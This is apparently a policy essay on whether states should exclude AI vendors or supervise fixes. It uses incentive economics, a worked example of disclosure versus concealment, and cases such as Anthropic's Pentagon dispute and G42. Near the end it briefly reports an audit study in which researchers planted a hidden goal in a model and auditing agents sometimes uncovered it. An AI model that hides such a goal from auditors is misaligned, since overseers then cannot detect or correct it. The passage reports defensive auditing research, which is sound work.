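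Asking for correction first leaves the faulty system in use for up to three weeks. That is acceptable for a missing document or a weak filter whose flaw few people know about. It is harder to defend when a chatbot is producing thousands of abusive pictures, because nobody can recall a picture that has spread. Indonesia and Malaysia had good reason to block Grok before they had agreed on a fix. A state can combine the two approaches by blocking the service at once and sending the written demand the same day.

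### Where no repair can count

All these procedures are designed for faults in what a company did or built. The American TikTok law instead made continued Chinese ownership the fault, so ByteDance could comply only by giving up control. The European Commission's proposal to list telecoms suppliers from countries of concern would likewise start with a company's origin. A company can't change its ownership or origin through an audit, a new filter or a better privacy policy.

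Where a company keeps its data is a separate issue from who owns it. DeepSeek could have resolved Italy's objection to its Chinese servers, though doing so would have been expensive, and South Korea readmitted the company after it changed its conduct. The US federal order against DeepSeek combines objections to data storage and ownership, and it does not specify what the company would have to show at the yearly review.

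The June order against Anthropic's models used nationality differently, barring customers because they were foreign. A hospital in Rome or an engineer in California with a foreign passport could do nothing to qualify and had to wait for the government to change its mind. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut them off a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

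A state may still have good reason to refuse a vendor because of its home government. If so, it should say openly that no repair will be enough, and separately list any faults the vendor could fix. The vendor can then decide whether to sell the business, leave the market or repair the product for customers elsewhere.

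## Which approach gives developers better reasons to be safe

A safety incentive is a reason, in money or market access, for a developer to prevent, find, disclose or fix dangers in its systems. These four behaviours cost different amounts, and a rule that encourages one can discourage another.

To prevent faults, a developer must pay for better training, filters and testing before release, and may launch later than its rivals. Looking for faults after release produces knowledge that a regulator may use against the company. Disclosing a fault tells the state about something it might never have found. Fixing a fault is often the cheapest of the four and the easiest to check, so a state can easily mistake it for prevention, searching or disclosure. Huawei fixed most of the faults that British inspectors reported, but its new software kept containing more faults of the same kinds.

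### The case for exclusion

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A state with few inspectors can therefore make up for missed offences with heavier penalties, and exclusion is the heaviest that a government can impose as a customer. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and George Stigler applied similar reasoning to officials. They proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing any caught taking bribes, so that a dishonest official would risk losing a valuable job. A government contract can work the same way if it is worth more to a developer than the business that would replace it.

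Exclusion makes developers safer only if the vendor values the market, the state has a fair chance of discovering faults and is willing to act on them, and the vendor could have avoided the ban by behaving better. Several of these conditions fail in DeepSeek's case. It earns little from American agencies, no change to its models would free it from Chinese law, and officials reportedly kept it off the Entity List for diplomatic reasons.

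Excluding developers for every fault also gives them no reason to prefer a small offence to a large one. Stigler observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, a developer that expects to be excluded for a minor flaw risks nothing more by hiding a major one.

A ban protects the state's own systems even if the vendor ignores it, which no fine can do. It also sends business to the vendor's competitors, so if the state bans the vendor for poor safety, safer companies gain customers. A ban on other grounds doesn't reward safety, because the replacement may be no safer.

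### The case for supervised fixes

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how a state can reward disclosure without giving up deterrence. The state charges anyone who reports their own offence slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they kept quiet. Offenders are then better off reporting, and the expected penalty for offending barely falls. The state also saves money on investigating people who have already come forward. When a developer reports a faulty AI model, customers also learn of the danger sooner.

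Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators begin with persuasion, move up through warnings and fines to revoking a company's licence if it does not cooperate, and move back down when it does. The threat of losing a licence makes the milder measures effective. FedRAMP's steps towards revoking a certification come close to this approach.

Both arguments assume that the vendor knows about its faults and wants to stay in the market, and that the state will punish it for hiding them. The last assumption is often doubtful. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High partly because agencies already depended on it, and CFIUS disclosed no fines in 2025. If the worst a vendor can expect is an order to do work it should have done anyway, it loses little by waiting for the order.

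The American officials who refused TikTok's offer had a different objection. They thought a company under a hostile government's influence might cooperate to keep its access, then use that access when the government told it to. A regulator that rewards good behaviour would reward this cooperation too. This is a serious objection to supervising vendors that a hostile state can command, but a much weaker one to supervising vendors that are merely careless.

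Environmental law offers some evidence that reducing fines for companies that disclose violations works. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. It can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and it excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. But these firms volunteered, so they may already have been inclined to improve.

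### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A developer can spend 5 on safety before release to cut the chance of a serious fault from 0.3 to 0.1. If a fault occurs, the developer knows about it and chooses whether to disclose it. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the state finds the fault with probability 0.4. Losing the market costs 100, and a supervised fix costs 10. The developer chooses whatever costs least on average.

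Suppose first that the state excludes a developer for any fault it learns of. A developer that discloses a fault loses 100, while one that conceals it loses 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so the developer conceals. Safety spending lowers the probability of a fault by 0.2, which saves 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average. Since the spending costs only 5, the developer invests in safety but conceals any faults that still occur.

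If the developer pays only for the supervised fix, disclosing costs 10 and concealing costs 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it conceals again. Safety spending now saves only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the developer does not invest either.

A combined rule can lead developers both to disclose faults and to invest. The state excludes a developer that concealed a fault, but lets one that disclosed it stay if it pays for the fix and a fine. Concealing still costs 40, so the developer discloses if the fix and the fine together cost less than 40. It invests if they cost more than 25, because 0.2 × 25 = 5. Any total between 25 and 40 works, such as a fix costing 10 plus a fine of 20.

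| Rule | Cost of concealing a fault | Cost of disclosing it | Saved by spending 5 on safety | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for every discovered fault | 40 | 100 | 8 | Invests, conceals |
| Supervised fix only | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | Does not invest, conceals |
| Fix and fine of 30 if disclosed, exclusion if concealed | 40 | 30 | 6 | Invests, discloses |
| The same, but the state excludes only half the time | 20 | 30 | 4 | Does not invest, conceals |
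| Exclusion because of nationality | No effect | No effect | 0 | Does not invest, has nothing to gain by disclosing |

The developer does slightly better under the combined rule than under exclusion for everything, with an average total cost of 8 instead of 9. The public does much better, because the chance that the product contains a serious fault known only to the developer is zero under the combined rule, compared with 6% under exclusion for everything and 18% under the fix-only rule.

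The fourth row shows how much depends on the state's willingness to act. If the state would exclude only half the developers it catches hiding a fault, concealment costs 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. A developer would disclose only if the charge were below 20, and invest only if a fault cost it more than 25, so no charge achieves both. A charge of 15 would bring disclosure without investment, and a charge of 30 would bring neither. With these figures, the state needs a more than 25% chance of both finding a hidden fault and acting on it. It could also achieve this by inspecting better. If it found 80% of hidden faults, excluding half the offenders would again make concealment cost 40.

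If a state excludes a developer because of its nationality, the developer's access to that market is the same whether or not its product has faults. It saves 5 by doing no safety work, and has no reason to spend that money unless customers elsewhere provide one.

### Developers that do not look, or fix faults in secret

In the example the developer always knows about its faults, but a real developer can avoid finding out. If the state does not treat ignorance as concealment, then under the combined rule with a charge of 30, a developer that never looks for a fault pays only if the state finds it, an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12. One that looks and reports pays 30 every time. Safety spending would save the ignorant developer only 2.4, so it would not invest in safety either. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that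 a firm that polices itself may mainly uncover offences for which it will then have to pay.

A state can respond by requiring certain tests before sale and treating a skipped test as concealment, which raises the cost of ignorance back to 40. It can also have outsiders look for problems, as METR and other assessors have begun to do inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though those companies invited them.

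A developer that runs a hosted service can also repair the fault overnight and tell nobody. In the example, this costs 10, while disclosing costs 30. Users get a safer product, but people the fault has already harmed do not hear about it, and rivals with the same weakness learn nothing. For disclosure to cost less than a secret repair, with the charge still high enough to encourage investment, the state would need a better than 15% chance of discovering a repaired fault later, because 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 25. It could improve its chances by requiring developers to keep old versions and incident logs for inspectors. Secret repairs are harder for a developer of open-weight models, since old copies stay in circulation and anyone can compare them with the new release.

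### What changes when developers race

A developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the delay costs the developer in the example another 10, safety costs 15 in total and is worthwhile only if a fault costs the developer more than 75. Concealment costs 40, so no fine for disclosed faults can encourage both testing and disclosure. The state would instead need to find more than three-quarters of hidden faults and exclude every offender. Alternatively, it could require the same testing of every competitor, so that no developer would lose customers by testing and the threshold would fall back to 25.

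*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to model teams racing towards a large prize. At each step, a team either takes precautions, which are slow and expensive, or skips them and risks a disaster that destroys its gains. When the prize is close, the result depends on how dangerous skipping is. If it is very dangerous, careful teams do better and caution spreads without regulation. If there is little danger, compulsory precautions mostly slow down useful work. The difficult cases are in between, where everyone would be better off if all were careful, but careless teams win.

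In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues compared punishing careless teams with rewarding careful ones. Punishment sometimes slowed careless teams, but it could also suppress innovation where the risk was low. Rewards avoided that problem and in several situations made safe development faster. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022) examined a system in which teams chose whether to promise safe conduct, with penalties for breaking the promise. In a short race, this gave good results at every level of risk studied.

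The arrangement in the third paper resembles a mitigation agreement, which a company signs voluntarily and can pay heavily for breaking. But a company usually signs a mitigation agreement because it would otherwise lose a deal. The models also assume that careless conduct is visible often enough to punish, and the modeller sets the level of danger. Nobody knows that level for real AI systems, so the models cannot show which situation today's developers are in. They do show why a penalty that works on a single company can fail when its rivals do not face it.

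### What other developers may learn from Anthropic's exclusion

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for openly refusing to drop two limits on military use, not for hiding a fault. Anthropic's supporters argued that punishing it would teach other developers to drop such limits or hide their doubts.

Anthropic told the federal court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported Anthropic in court, a national grocery chain, a pharmaceutical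 company and several financial firms were also reluctant to start or continue working with it. The revenue figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and Judge Lin's injunction in March prevented much of what the company feared.

The exclusion also burdened companies that had no part in the dispute. Microsoft (2026), which builds Claude into products it sells to the military, complained to the court that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no such period. Four trade groups said in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that their members used Claude to write and test code, and often could not tell afterwards which lines it had written. Some members expected to need at least six months to replace it. Software companies therefore have a reason to avoid building on any model whose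 developer might quarrel with the government, which would put commercial pressure on developers that have never sold to the Pentagon.

Several groups predicted that the designation would affect other companies. TechNet and its allies wrote that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Microsoft warned that some might give up government work. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and four other groups argued that the designation would show businesses what happens to those who disagree with the government. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also backed Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). They considered the two limits technically justified, as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier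 AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), but thought there were various ways to establish them.

Most of these claims are predictions by people with a stake in the result. The trade groups' members sell software on their standard terms and do not want agencies to treat a dispute over terms as a security threat. The employees had less to gain, since their companies compete with Anthropic, and they signed in a personal capacity. The government did not dispute to Judge Lin that measures like these would discourage an ordinary speaker, but that is a legal test, and nobody measured what developers did.

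### The government's reply

The government's lawyers argued that it had not punished speech. They told Lin that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying anything in public. On this account, developers should learn that they cannot sell a product to the military and keep control over its lawful uses, a condition any buyer might set. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

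The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation accepts part of this. It wrote that a government choosing a vendor must consider the ethical limits the vendor places on its product, and that the department could have ended the contract over those limits. But it objected to the attempt to also cut Anthropic off from unrelated business.

The government later narrowed that attempt. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude on other work, or even from using a general Claude licence to write software for a military system. A developer that took these statements at face value would expect to lose some Pentagon sales but not its whole business. But Hegseth's February announcement had threatened much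 more, and customers reacted before the lawyers withdrew the threat.

One could also reasonably argue that the exclusion left room for safety warnings. A developer could accept the "any lawful use" term and still give the department its test results, including evidence that the model is unreliable at choosing targets. The military would then decide knowing those results. If developers believed this argument, the exclusion would discourage them from keeping a veto but not from disclosing dangers.

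Michael's memo weakens that argument, because he cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. A developer can't be sure which part of its behaviour would count against it, so it has reason to keep quiet as well as comply. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling adds to the uncertainty. CCIA, one of the four trade groups, says the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. Since the majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter, a developer that trained a restriction into its model for safety reasons cannot rely on those reasons as a defence.

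### The terms that rivals accepted

The behaviour of rival developers is better evidence than the predictions, though it is also ambiguous. On February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI and Google to accept "all lawful purposes" before their models could enter classified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed. The exclusion came later, so it cannot have caused xAI's decision, although the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic may have.

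In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department, which Altman said reflected those principles. If so, the department was willing to buy from a company that held similar views, as long as the company did not claim the right to decide what was permitted. Critics can reply that a limit may not restrain the customer much if the customer interprets it.

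Microsoft's example also counts against the strongest predictions. Eleven days after Hegseth announced the designation, Microsoft, a major military supplier, told a federal court that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or allow machines to start a war by themselves. It was arguing against its own customer, but it had not refused a contract, and it added that it believed the government respected its position.

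The Pentagon had earlier treated Google, another reluctant developer, more gently. More than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's software to identify objects in drone footage, and Google later declined to seek follow-on contracts. Over the next three years it won other defence and intelligence work, including a share of a large CIA cloud contract, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Other companies also remained willing to work with the Pentagon, whose innovation unit reported 60 applicants for one AI project. Google's case was easier for the Pentagon because the company stopped offering a service, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a model on restricted terms. Anthropic had also offered to help with a switch to another supplier, which would have made the two cases more alike.

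It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's exclusion discouraged some companies from insisting on usage limits, but nobody appears to have counted how many developers loosened their limits, or stopped publishing unfavourable test results, because of it. A researcher could compare companies' policies and safety reports from before and after March 2026, using developers with no defence business as a comparison group.

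### When a reported flaw leads to a ban

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models are closer to the worked example, because they followed a report of a specific weakness. Masnick (2026) noted on the technology blog Techdirt that Amazon, which told the government about the weakness, is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

A company that sees a report lead to a ban may hesitate to report a flaw in a partner's model. Yet Amazon did report the flaw, even though it could lose money as an investor. The ban was also short, so the consequences for Anthropic were more severe than a simple fix and much less severe than permanent exclusion, which is roughly what the combined rule requires. But no published rule had set those consequences in advance. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model cannot tell whether reporting it would lead to a phone call or a shutdown, and if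 it fears a shutdown, it will conceal the weakness.

### G42 and the price of American chips

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest case of a company changing its conduct to keep its access to American technology. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and American officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese companies could expose American technology to Beijing. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides and needed American chips.

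G42 came under further pressure in January 2024, when the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on it. The company soon sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement that the two companies had developed in consultation with both governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

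All the conditions that make exclusion effective were present in G42's case. The company could not easily replace American chips, Washington controlled their export, and G42 could do what Washington wanted. Complying also brought a large reward, in line with Han and colleagues' work on incentives. ByteDance could not win approval with its safeguards because the objection was to its ownership. G42 had to change its suppliers and investments, which it could do without changing its owner or country.

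G42 may have succeeded partly because of diplomacy, since the Emirates are an American partner with a lot of money to invest. The assurance agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly G42 removed the equipment. The case is about suppliers and security, and it provides no evidence that G42 made its AI models less likely to cause harm.

### How AI safety differs from these cases

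Faults in an AI model may be harder to find than the example assumes. Anthropic's researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and a single AI agent found it in 13% of attempts. At that rate, a developer in the example would expect to lose only 13 by concealing a fault, and no charge would make it both invest and disclose. Combined investigations found the goal 42% of the time, and at that rate a charge between 25 and 42 would achieve both. These rates come from one model with one kind of fault, but they suggest that better auditing could matter more than heavier penalties.

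A government purchaser also controls only part of a developer's income, so a developer with few government customers may barely notice a federal ban. The ban protects only federal systems, so it does not cover harm done elsewhere, such as when a chatbot helps a criminal or misleads a patient. Export controls affect a much larger share of a developer's business, as Anthropic found in June, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, not to set a safety standard.

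A penalty also comes after the fault, which may be too late for the most serious dangers. A company whose model helps someone cause a catastrophe may be unable to pay for even a small part of the damage, so even certain punishment gives it too little reason to prevent one. For these dangers, the state would have to demand evidence of safety before release, while it can still withhold permission and the developer can still fix the model.
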